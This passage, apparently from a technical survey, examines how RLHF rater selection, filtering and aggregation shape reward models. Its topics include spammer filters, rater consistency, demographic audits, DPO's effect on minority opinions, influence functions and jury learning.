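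Of the 123 DICES raters, 104 (85%) aren't spammers, and neither are 167 of the 207 survey respondents (81%), so a filter that removes nobody classifies those people correctly. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing an honest rater subtracts one, so a filter is more accurate than no filter only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

On the survey, no filter was more accurate than removing nobody at any cutoff, so at least half of the people removed at each cutoff were honest. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa were more accurate than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they were most accurate at 2–4%. That is at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers were still in the data at the best setting. CrowdTruth quickly became less accurate than removing nobody.

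Fleisig and colleagues also measured how filtering changed the answers by comparing, for each item, the average answer of the remaining raters with that of all the honest raters. With every filter on both datasets, the difference eventually grew as the filter removed more people, though on the survey it barely changed while the filters removed fewer than 5% of respondents. CrowdTruth distorted the DICES averages fastest and reduced the variety of answers most. A developer who kept filtering to catch the remaining spammers would mostly have removed honest people with unusual opinions.

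The filters did badly partly because they were designed to catch spammers who answered more randomly than honest raters. Most spammers' answers were indistinguishable from those of honest raters, and the spammers who did stand out were less random because they tended to repeat the same answer.

Filtering raters by raw agreement can remove honest raters before it removes a spammer who always gives the most common answer. Suppose that on every item, 70% of honest raters say "safe" and 30% say "unsafe", and that the dissenters vary from item to item. Two honest raters then agree $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, while a spammer who always clicks "safe" agrees with an honest rater 70% of the time.

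The researchers tested this idea by replacing the real spammers with artificial ones. When the artificial spammers answered at random, all three filters worked well. When they always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets. MACE found all of them on DICES-350, as expected of a method that models people's habits. But it failed on the survey, where the same answer was the most common one for most questions, because it treated that answer as correct and rated the spammers as highly competent.

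The experiment used only two datasets, and the raters in them did not compare pairs of AI answers. It also didn't include training reward models on the filtered data, so it doesn't show how much the distortion would affect an AI system. It does show that a low agreement score is poor evidence that a particular rater is a spammer. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence other than the ratings, such as the time a rater spends on each item and test questions with known answers.

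### Consistent raters judge more harshly

Another approach is to compare raters with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores drawn at random}}$$

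A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all themes. A lower ratio means that the rater scores prompts on the same theme more alike. The ratio uses only the rater's own scores, so it does not penalize raters for disagreeing with others.

The filter still favors raters who give higher harm scores. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than those in the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters that voted by majority on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

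Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a warning against counting unstable judgments equally with stable ones. If the inconsistent raters had no real opinion, their votes made the verdicts too permissive. But a high ratio may also reflect careful judgment. Suppose some prompts about self-harm ask for methods and others ask how to recognize warning signs. A rater who scores them all near 90 gets a low ratio, while one who gives 90 to the requests for methods and 10 to the questions about warning signs gets a high ratio. Raters who condemn whole topics would then look both harsher and more consistent, even if they were no more attentive.

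Age, race, gender, income, politics and the other traits in the data explained very little of the raters' inconsistency. Dropping the less consistent half of raters might therefore make the reward model stricter while leaving their demographic mix almost unchanged, and an audit that checked only demographics could miss the change.

A cleaner test is to show raters exactly the same item twice. In PRISM, another public dataset of ratings, one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. Scores that vary this much can hardly reflect a stable minority preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would cost $250.

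A rater with a settled but unpopular opinion easily passes a consistency check that repeats items, but so does a spammer who always clicks "safe". Repeated items catch only random clicking, so a developer needs something else to catch fixed answers. Test questions with obvious answers would work if "safe" were right for some and "unsafe" for others.

### When dissent is a reason to remove someone

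Whether a developer should remove honest raters for disagreeing depends on what the raters are for. Coyne applies the three roles described earlier (extending the developer's judgment, giving evidence, and holding authority) to the hiring and checking of raters:

| Role of the raters | Whom to hire | Is agreement among raters a sign of quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People likely to answer as the developer would | Yes |
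| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Yes |
| Give evidence about a community's opinions | A representative sample, or people who know those opinions well | No |
| Hold authority | A random, representative sample | No |

If raters extend the developer's judgment, dissent is enough to justify removing them. If they give evidence about a fact, dissent matters only as a sign of error, and the log-odds weights above are appropriate as long as the reliability estimates are sound. In the last two cases, removing dissenters defeats the purpose of collecting their judgments. The developer can still remove someone for not doing the task, but needs evidence other than the rater's opinions, such as failed attention checks.

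Coyne classifies InstructGPT as an attempt to extend the researchers' judgment. On that reading, the screening test worked as intended by giving weight to the researchers' views. A critic would have to argue that OpenAI's researchers were the wrong people to decide, rather than that the test distorted anyone's vote.

But Coyne also finds that two parts of the test conflict. The test asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitivities they could recognize, which makes sense if they know things the researchers don't. It also favored candidates who flagged the same text as the researchers, so someone who recognized an insult the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it.

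The raters' instructions were to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne argues that this leaves unclear whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Raters who interpret the task differently will disagree even if they have the same values, and a filter based on agreement will then remove those with the less common interpretation.

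In Coyne's view, Anthropic's 2022 project comes closer to using raters as evidence. Anthropic chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. It banned a small number whose work was very poor. This approach avoids penalizing disagreement directly, although people who write sophisticated messages may also share certain tastes in answers.

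A developer can also publicly describe its raters as having one role while screening them for another. Coyne warns that this can make responsibility appear to shift from the company to its raters. For example, a company that hired only people who agreed with its staff, then presented their ratings as the public's judgment, would still have made most of the decisions itself.

Coyne recommends treating each quality separately. A company could use its own taste to select raters who judge tone, hire people with medical knowledge to check dosages, and draw a representative sample to decide how an AI system should handle political controversies. Each group would need its own filter. The developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts in the final reward, and Coyne leaves open who should decide this.

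Some questions may call for giving dissenters more weight. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority group, raters from that group should perhaps count for more than others. One reason, from Coyne, is that people in a particular situation are often the only ones who can foresee how a decision will harm them. If they see a harm that other raters miss, a method that infers reliability from agreement will give them less weight on the questions they understand best.

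## Which groups trained reward models agree with

The earlier cases start with the raters. An auditor can also start with a finished reward model and check which groups' survey answers it scores highly. This requires no record of who the raters were, so anyone who can run the model can do it. But high agreement doesn't show that a group's preferences shaped the model, because a group can agree with a reward model it had no part in training.

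### Turning scores into opinions

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) audited seven openly available reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public test of such models. Elle ran them in 2024, and the largest has 13 billion parameters, so they are well behind the best current models.

The main results come from OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. It records the answers of 60 groups, defined by 12 traits such as age, income and religion. Elle also used PRISM, the dataset with the three ratings of one greeting. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models and rated the answers (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The dataset links each rating to the person who gave it and their background.

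For each question, Elle gave the reward model the question, the list of choices and one choice as the answer, and recorded the score. After doing this for every choice, Elle turned the scores into shares with a formula called softmax:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Here $q$ is the question and $c$ is one of the choices. With two choices, this is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model.

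One Pew question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. Suppose a reward model scores the four answers, from "definitely" to "definitely not", at 1, 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them shares of 20%, 53%, 20% and 7%. Now suppose a group of respondents split 10%, 40%, 35% and 15%. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving people 0.41 steps along the scale on average. The most anyone could move is three steps, so the alignment score is $1 - 0.41/3$, or 0.86. Elle averaged these scores over all the questions. (The choices in PRISM have no natural order, so Elle used a different distance there.)

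### The same groups tend to rank high

Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups. On PRISM, alignment with respondents overall ranged from 0.73 for the Beaver model to 0.93 for one built on Pythia, an open language model.

But when Elle ranked the groups by how well they matched each reward model, the seven rankings were similar. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.67 on OpinionQA. The models aligned best with people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 and people who chose "other" as their political party also ranked high. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

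The models agreed about some traits much more than others:

| Trait | Average rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Political ideology | 0.69 |
| Religion | 0.67 |
| Region | 0.45 |
| Gender | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

Gender and citizenship have only two groups each, so two models either rank the groups in the same order (a correlation of 1) or in opposite orders (−1). The average correlation for gender, 0.43 over the 21 pairs of models, means that six models ranked the groups one way and one ranked them the other way. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight, so this is little evidence of a shared bias. The citizenship figure means a five-to-two split. The models were also only moderately consistent on region and education, the traits in Elle's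 main finding. On PRISM, the correlations for seven traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

Elle interprets the shared order as a consistent social bias. Part of it may come from shared training data, since three of the seven models are from the OpenAssistant project.

Part of the difference between groups may also come from the metric. If a reward model gives every answer to the robot question the same score, each answer gets a share of 25%. The model's alignment with the group above, which split 10%, 40%, 35% and 15%, is 0.92. Its alignment with a more united group that split 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% is only 0.65. The model therefore appears to favor the first group even though it scores all the answers equally.

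People with extreme political views probably give more uniform answers than moderates do. If so, they would rank low in agreement with any reward model whose scores are nearly equal or close to random. Running the audit on a model with equal scores would show how much of the ranking this explains.

Elle also tried adding a group's description to the prompt, or an instruction to answer as a member of that group. These changes had little effect, and most models matched the group better without them. So if a reward model matches some group poorly, a developer probably can't fix it with a prompt.

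### Agreement without influence

The Pew respondents didn't provide the training preferences for any of these reward models. For at least one, Starling, the preferences came from AI systems rather than people, so any match between Starling and the opinions of low-income Americans isn't the result of low-income raters outvoting others.

The match could come from pretraining. Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned from a huge body of text, then train it on preferences to make a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

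Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama, variations of "Freedom".

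Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models, using identical comparisons and training settings within each pair. The two models still differed in their values, even though they had learned from the same raters with the same label shares. The gap narrowed with more comparisons, but it took roughly 100,000 to overcome most of it, while OpenAI used around 16,000 for WebGPT's final reward models. With reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's language model, the gap to the other two remained even after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's pair still differed clearly after more than 630,000, although that team's training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

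Measuring influence requires changing who supplies the preferences and seeing how the outcome changes. Kirk and colleagues did this for the choice of an AI model rather than the training of a reward model. They repeatedly drew panels of PRISM participants, identified each panel's favorite of the 21 AI models, and calculated how well that choice suited other people. In the US sample, panels of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than panels of 100 people drawn from everyone. Panels of 100 white participants made slightly better choices for the whole population than mixed panels, but worse choices for non-white participants.

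The experiment was designed so that each panel decided alone. It therefore shows what others lose when one group decides, but not that any group does so in practice. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

Chua and colleagues cite an experiment by Ali and colleagues on toxicity ratings as evidence that the demographic mix of raters can change how a trained model behaves. However, a group can influence a model's behavior without coming close to deciding it.

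### What DPO does to majority and minority choices

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains an AI system on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the ideal case described earlier, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $e^{\beta d}$, where $d$ is the gap between their scores. DPO uses this relation in reverse and calculates the gap from the change in the odds:

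$$d = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

Training then minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss computed from this gap, $d$, which researchers call the reward margin of the comparison. The margin is positive if training has moved the system toward the answer the rater chose, and negative if training has moved it away.

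Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, tracked these margins separately for majority and minority opinions. They took survey questions on global issues and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write a reply for each opinion. They then built comparisons that preferred each opinion about as often as people in a given country held it, with the rejected opinion picked at random. During DPO training, the margins rose for comparisons that favored the most common opinion, but stayed negative and fell further for those that favored the least common one.

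Any good fit with a single score would produce this result, though Yao and colleagues see it as a failure of DPO. On one question, about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of respondents chose "somewhat good job" and 8% chose "very bad job". If each rejected opinion is equally likely to be any of the others, seven out of eight comparisons between these two answers favor "somewhat good". The fitted gap is then $\ln 7$, or 1.95, so the margin is 1.95 for comparisons that favor the common opinion and −1.95 for those that favor the rare one. Both margins start at zero, so one must rise and the other must fall. In the Malaysian example, the 40 raters who chose "1963" likewise end up with a margin of −0.41.

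The margins therefore show that one score can't satisfy both sides. They don't show that the majority got more than its share. For that, the better evidence is how far the trained system's opinions were from the country's actual distribution, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. These are the results for Pythia-2.8B, the larger of the two language models they trained:

| Country | After learning to imitate the preferred replies | After DPO |
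|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 |

DPO made the match much worse in all three countries, possibly because it counts the majority's advantage twice. The system had already learned from imitation roughly how common each opinion was, so its odds in the climate example would have been about 7 to 1. DPO then multiplies those odds by $7^\beta$, which makes them 49 to 1 even at $\beta = 1$.

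Yao and colleagues got closer to the real distributions by training the system to first choose an opinion at the right rate and then write a reply expressing it. For the United States, this reduced the distance to 0.068. The experiment used synthetic replies and two small language models, so the size of the effect may differ in a modern system.

### Why training may learn the majority first

A minority can also lose out because training stops too early. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analyze gradient descent, the standard way to fit a neural network, which repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. They split the total loss into a majority part and a minority part:

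$$L(\theta) = L_1(\theta) + L_0(\theta)$$

Each training step follows the combined slope of the majority's and minority's parts of the loss. If the minority supplies few examples, its slope is small, so nearly every step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's. The exceptions occur close to points where the majority's slope is almost zero. Bachoc and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, these exceptions all lie in small regions around the solutions that training on the majority alone would find.

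They illustrate this with a single parameter $x$. The majority's loss, $x^2/2$, is lowest at 0. The minority's loss, $0.01(x-c)^2/2$, is lowest at $c$ but counts for a hundredth as much. Training that starts at $-2c$ with a step size of 0.01 takes about 525 steps to reach 0, the majority's ideal. The combined loss is lowest slightly further on, at $c/101$. Covering 99% of that last short distance takes about 456 more steps because the slope there is gentle.

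In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one of the ten classes was cut to 1% of its usual size. For about 60 passes through the data, a common type of image network recognized almost none of the rare class. It took nearly four times as long to reach 90% accuracy on that class as on the whole dataset. The delay was shorter for larger networks but still substantial.

More training helped because the rare images didn't conflict with the others. A network can learn to recognize both trucks and frogs. Similarly, a reward model could learn the tastes of the few raters who asked about gardening without changing its scores for other topics, and stopping early might keep it from learning them. But if two groups judge the same answers in opposite ways and nothing in the data identifies the groups, longer training only brings the scores closer to the pooled result. In the example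 with $x$, that result is just 1% of the way from the majority's ideal to the minority's. The minority margins under DPO fit this second case, since they kept getting worse during training.

We also can't use the theory to predict how long the delay would be for a reward model. Bachoc and colleagues ran their experiments on images and tables, while a reward model starts from a pretrained language model and may see each comparison only a few times.

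### Tracing a score back to its raters

Influence functions, introduced earlier as a cheap substitute for refitting, can connect a trained reward model to the labels behind it. The influence of a comparison $z$ on some quantity $f$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z).$$

The formula estimates how fast $f$ would change if this comparison counted slightly more. It starts with the direction in which the comparison pushes the parameters, then uses $H$, the curvature of the total loss, to adjust for how strongly the rest of the data constrains movement in that direction. Finally, it calculates how much $f$ would change if the parameters moved that way.

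In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, $f$ is the reward model's loss on a small set of trusted comparisons, so a high value means the label makes the model worse on those comparisons. The researchers tested the method by planting errors in a set of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset. In one test they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers, and in another 4.17% to favor answers that flattered or agreed with the user. Given one planted error and one untouched label, the method ranked the planted error as more harmful 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery.

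On the original labels, 47 of the 100 comparisons the method flagged were mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But the method depends heavily on the trusted set. When the researchers took that set from a different dataset, the 80% figure fell to 62%. Whoever picks the trusted comparisons also decides which raters look biased, much as OpenAI's researchers did when they screened contractors.

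One could audit raters instead of labels by choosing the score gap between two answers as $f$ and adding up the influence of each rater's comparisons. In the Malaysian example, each vote for "1957" adds an estimated 0.017 or so to the gap, so removing eight should reduce it from 0.41 to 0.27, close to the exact value of 0.26.

If the auditor adds up the estimated effects of each group's votes, a majority that wins every decision and the minority it outvotes would appear equally influential. The 40 votes for "1963" each have an estimated effect of −0.025, for a total of −1, while the 60 votes on the other side total 1. The two totals always cancel because the gradients from all the comparisons sum to zero at the minimum of the loss.

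Estimating the effect of reversing labels avoids this problem. Reversing a vote moves the gap by about 0.042, whichever answer the vote favored, so the group with 60 votes can change the result more than the group with 40.

### Is any group a near-dictator?

The claim that some groups nearly decide alone rests mainly on experiments with constructed groups. In *No Preference Left Behind*, the researchers added conflicting preferences to the data. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes 60 simulated raters in three equal groups. One group prefers concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers, each with 80–85% consistency. The disagreement is also constructed in the majority and minority experiments for MaxMin-RLHF, a training method meant to protect the worst-off group.

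These experiments are good evidence that pooling can let one group override another, because the researchers know exactly what each group wants. They don't show how often real raters form such consistent, opposing blocs. Elle's audit covers real reward models, but it can't separate the effect of raters from that of pretraining.

No published study appears to have measured a rater or group dominating the reward model of a deployed AI system. The nearest measured case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough, which would be one or two votes in a dataset of 50,000.

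Those votes were pivotal because the leading models were almost tied. The same few votes would not have changed the order if one model had held a clear lead, so the people who cast them were not near-dictators. The method also searches for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking, whoever cast them, rather than testing the influence of one person or group.

The limited evidence from real raters suggests that influence is more spread out. In one test, InstructGPT's reward model depended only a little on which of the screened raters it learned from, which would be surprising if a few people's unusual tastes decided the scores. But that test averaged over all the raters' comparisons, so it could have missed a small group that dominated one topic.

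A few like-minded raters could therefore plausibly decide almost entirely how a reward model scores answers on a narrow topic if they supplied most of the labels for it, as WebGPT's top five contractors could have done. There is no good evidence that any demographic group has that much influence over a whole reward model.

Researchers could test this with a dataset that identifies its raters, such as PRISM. They would pick the comparisons on which one group disagrees with everyone else, train a reward model, and count how often it scores the group's choice higher. Then they would reverse the group's labels and train again from the same language model. If the group were a near-dictator, the first model would agree with its original labels on almost all of the disputed comparisons, and the second would agree with the reversed labels. If the scores stayed the same, the first model's agreement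 with the group would have come from somewhere else, such as pretraining.

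## Jury learning: choosing whose predicted votes count

A developer can also choose the weights deliberately. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts how every rater in a dataset would judge a new item and lets its user decide whose predicted votes count. The system classifies online comments as toxic or not toxic. Because it is not a reward model, its results are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

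The training data contains 107,620 social media comments. Five raters scored each one from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters scored an average of about 31 comments each. If a score of 1 or more counts as "toxic", raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time. The raters also reported traits such as their gender, race, age, education and political affiliation.

### From ratings to a verdict

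No rater saw more than a tiny fraction of the comments, so the system must predict almost every vote. It works much like a film recommendation service. A language model turns the comment's text into a list of numbers, and training produces another list for each rater and each group. A second network combines these lists to predict the score a particular rater would give the comment. The group lists draw on ratings from everyone in the group, which helps when a rater has scored few comments. The rater's own list captures how that person differs from the group.

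The user then fills the seats of a jury, 12 by default. A seat can specify a trait, a combination of traits or a particular person. For each new comment, the system:

1. draws raters at random who fit the seats;
2. predicts each juror's score;
3. averages the 12 scores into a verdict;
4. repeats this for many juries (100 in the main test) and takes the median verdict.

If $f(x,j)$ is the predicted score of juror $j$ for comment $x$, and $J_t$ is the $t$-th jury, the result is

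$$v(x) = \operatorname*{median}_{t=1,\dots,100}\; \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j \in J_t} f(x,j).$$

The comment counts as toxic if $v(x)$ is at least 1. The median limits the effect of badly wrong predictions for a few jurors, but it doesn't correct errors shared by most of the predictions.

With this many juries, the result is usually close to a weighted average of the groups' mean predicted scores, where each group's weight is its share of the seats. Suppose the predicted scores for a comment average 1.6 among women and 0.6 among men. A jury of four women and eight men gives about 0.93, so the comment is labeled not toxic. A jury of five women and seven men gives about 1.02, so it is labeled toxic. The number of women who rated comments for the original dataset doesn't affect the result, except that more ratings may improve the predictions.

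Averaging scores also takes into account how strongly jurors feel, which fitting a Bradley-Terry model to plain choices does not. Three jurors who each give a comment a 4 can get it labeled toxic even if the other nine give it a 0.

### Counterfactual juries

The system can also search for the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict. Gordon and colleagues call the result a counterfactual jury. Let $p_k$ be the number of seats group $k$ has now, $p_k^*$ the number it would have after the change, and $s_k$ its predicted score. To turn "not toxic" into "toxic", the search solves

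$$\min_{p^*}\; \sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p_k^* = 12, \quad \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k^* s_k > 1,$$

where the new seat numbers must be whole and can't be negative. In the example with four women and eight men, the answer is to give one man's seat to a woman.

This search shows what the verdict would have been with different jurors, so it can be used to audit whether the jury's membership was decisive. If moving one seat reverses the verdict, the exact membership decided the case. If no allocation reverses it, every group's predicted score is on the same side of the threshold, and membership made no difference. A developer could run the search on thousands of comments and count how often each group's seats mattered.

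The formula doesn't always find the change that involves the fewest people. Moving two seats from one group to another gives a total of $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$, while moving three seats between three separate pairs of groups gives only 6. An auditor who wants to know the fewest jurors that must be replaced to reverse a decision should count seats instead of squaring the differences.

The search also doesn't change the training data. A single model trained on everyone's ratings predicts all the votes, so removing one group's ratings might change the votes it predicts for other groups. Measuring that would require retraining, as with the removal effect described earlier.

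### What the moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues first tested the predictions on 5,000 comments that the model had not seen. They measured the average gap between predicted and actual scores:

| Information the model used | Average error for individual raters |
|---|---|
| Text only (a standard classifier) | 0.90 |
| Text and the rater's group traits | 0.81 |
| Text, group traits and the rater's identity | 0.61 |

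Knowing the individual rater helped much more than knowing only the rater's groups. The standard classifier was much worse for some groups than others, with an error of 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. The full model reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65.

An error of 0.61 is still large when a single point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic", but some of the errors cancel when the system averages over a jury. On comments that ten people had rated, the full model's prediction of their average score was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. The full model had an advantage in this comparison because its input included the identities of the ten raters, and the classifier's did not.

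The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to design a jury for an imaginary platform. They left two juries out of the analysis because the moderators who designed them had misunderstood the category "Other". The raters who produced the original labels were 74% White. About three quarters of the members of the moderators' juries were non-White, 2.9 times the share among the original raters, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments targeted.

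For the kinds of jurors the moderators picked, the standard classifier had an average error of 1.05, compared with 0.62 for the full model. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to be on divisive comments, where pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

That 13.6% doesn't measure the effect of jury membership alone, because the comparison also changed the model. A jury with the same mix of people as the original raters might have reversed some of those decisions too, since the full model predicts average scores differently. Running such a jury would separate the two effects.

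### Simulated jurors for reward models

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, applies the idea to reward models. Training a separate reward model for every rater would take far too much data, so Freedman uses a low-rank model, which assumes that everyone's tastes are mixtures of a few shared ones. Rater $n$'s reward for an answer is

$$r_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\, v_k(x,y),$$

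where the $K$ functions $v_k$ are the same for everybody and the weights $w_{nk}$ belong to the rater. Once the shared functions exist, adding a juror means estimating only $K$ numbers. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough.

In the earlier example with length and number of sources, the pooled fit scored $c'$ below $c$, even though every rater preferred $c'$. With separate weights for each rater, every simulated juror would rank $c'$ above $c$ if the estimated weights were accurate enough.

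Each time the AI system has to answer, it writes several candidate answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Reinforcement learning therefore has no combined reward score to amplify.

Freedman tested this with simulated people from three periods, giving each person weights on six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. The 16th-century group, for example, put more weight on authority and purity. Each jury had 30 members, and the mixed jury drew equally on the three periods. An AI model wrote the candidate answers. The table gives the number of the answer that won most often over 200 random draws of jurors. (Plurality counts first choices, and instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices.)

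| Question | Jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 16th century | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | 20th century | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| | 21st century | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Mixed | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Marriage | 16th century | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | 20th century | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | 21st century | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| | Mixed | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On both questions, the voting rule determined whether the mixed jury chose the 16th-century favorite or the 20th-century one. The 16th-century jurors agreed with each other far more than the others did, so they probably gave most of their first choices to one answer while the other 20 jurors split theirs. Plurality and instant runoff favor a group that concentrates its first choices in this way. Some of these wins were narrow. For example, on gender equality, answer 6 won under plurality in only 55% of the draws.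 On a third question, about witchcraft, all four rules gave the mixed jury the same winner.

So giving each group the same number of seats doesn't determine how much influence it has. Freedman prefers instant runoff because near-copies of an answer don't affect the result.

The estimated reward models agreed with the simulated people's true preferences on 86–91% of answer pairs. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because Freedman generated those preferences from the same six concerns the method used to fit them. Real raters may care about things that any small set of shared functions would miss.

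Freedman also considers a jury that replaces its members as society changes. Suppose it keeps everyone recruited in the last $\omega$ rounds, and the population's values move by at most $\delta$ per round. The distance between the jury's values and the population's is then at most

$$\text{average error in estimating jurors} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}.$$

With a window of five rounds, out-of-date jurors add at most $2\delta$. A longer window includes more jurors, which reduces sampling error, but their views are older. The first term is an average, so it can be small even if the model's predictions for a few unusual jurors are badly wrong.

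### Generous and harsh raters

Raters also use scales differently. Someone who rarely gives an answer less than 70 out of 100 may have the same preferences as someone who rarely gives more than 50. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts for this after training the reward model. Rater $j$'s score for an answer with reward $r$ is modeled as

$$s = \alpha_j r + \beta_j + \text{noise},$$

where the slope $\alpha_j$ measures how strongly the rater's scores respond to the reward and the offset $\beta_j$ measures how generous the rater is.

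Fitting both numbers separately for each rater works badly when there are few ratings. PEBS (short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) therefore pulls each estimate toward the population's average. For the offset, the final estimate is

$$\omega_j\,\hat\beta_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\beta_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j},$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the rater's own estimate, $\tau^2$ is how much true offsets vary between raters, and $V_j$ is the uncertainty of this rater's estimate. (This $\omega_j$ is unrelated to the jury's window.) With the variances Raj reports for PRISM, a rater with six ratings keeps about 56% of their own offset, and one with 50 ratings keeps about 91%.

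On 1,394 PRISM participants, PEBS had a typical error of 23.33 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25.52 when everyone had the same slope and offset and 23.73 for separate fits without shrinkage. PEBS reduced the error of the shared fit by 8.58% on PRISM and by 9.66% on the PluriHarms harm ratings.

Most of the improvement on PRISM came from the offsets. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. PEBS therefore mainly learns how generous each rater is and captures little about which answers they like. As long as a rater's slope is positive, the adjustment can't change which of two answers scores higher for that person. The reward model scored the preferred answer higher in 68.34% of pairs, with or without PEBS.

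PEBS could therefore change the result of a jury that averages predicted scores, as in Gordon and colleagues' system, because a generous or harsh juror moves the average. It would not change the votes in Freedman's system, which uses only each juror's ranking.

Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of the PRISM participants. It pulls raters with few ratings most strongly toward the average, so a person with unusual habits and little data looks more typical than they are. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters wherever extreme views matter to the decision.

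### A seat may go to a poor likeness

Giving dissenters jury seats helps them only if the model predicts their votes correctly. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods for predicting individual raters on 46 datasets of text ratings. The methods were less accurate for people who disagreed more with other raters. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. On a 100-point scale, that would raise a typical error from 25 points to about 30.

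The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference. Paying dissenters to rate more items may therefore not solve the problem, although the study only compared people who happened to supply more or fewer ratings.

Some of this pattern is unavoidable because no method can predict random clicks. The study is correlational and doesn't separate careless raters from people with firm but unpopular views.

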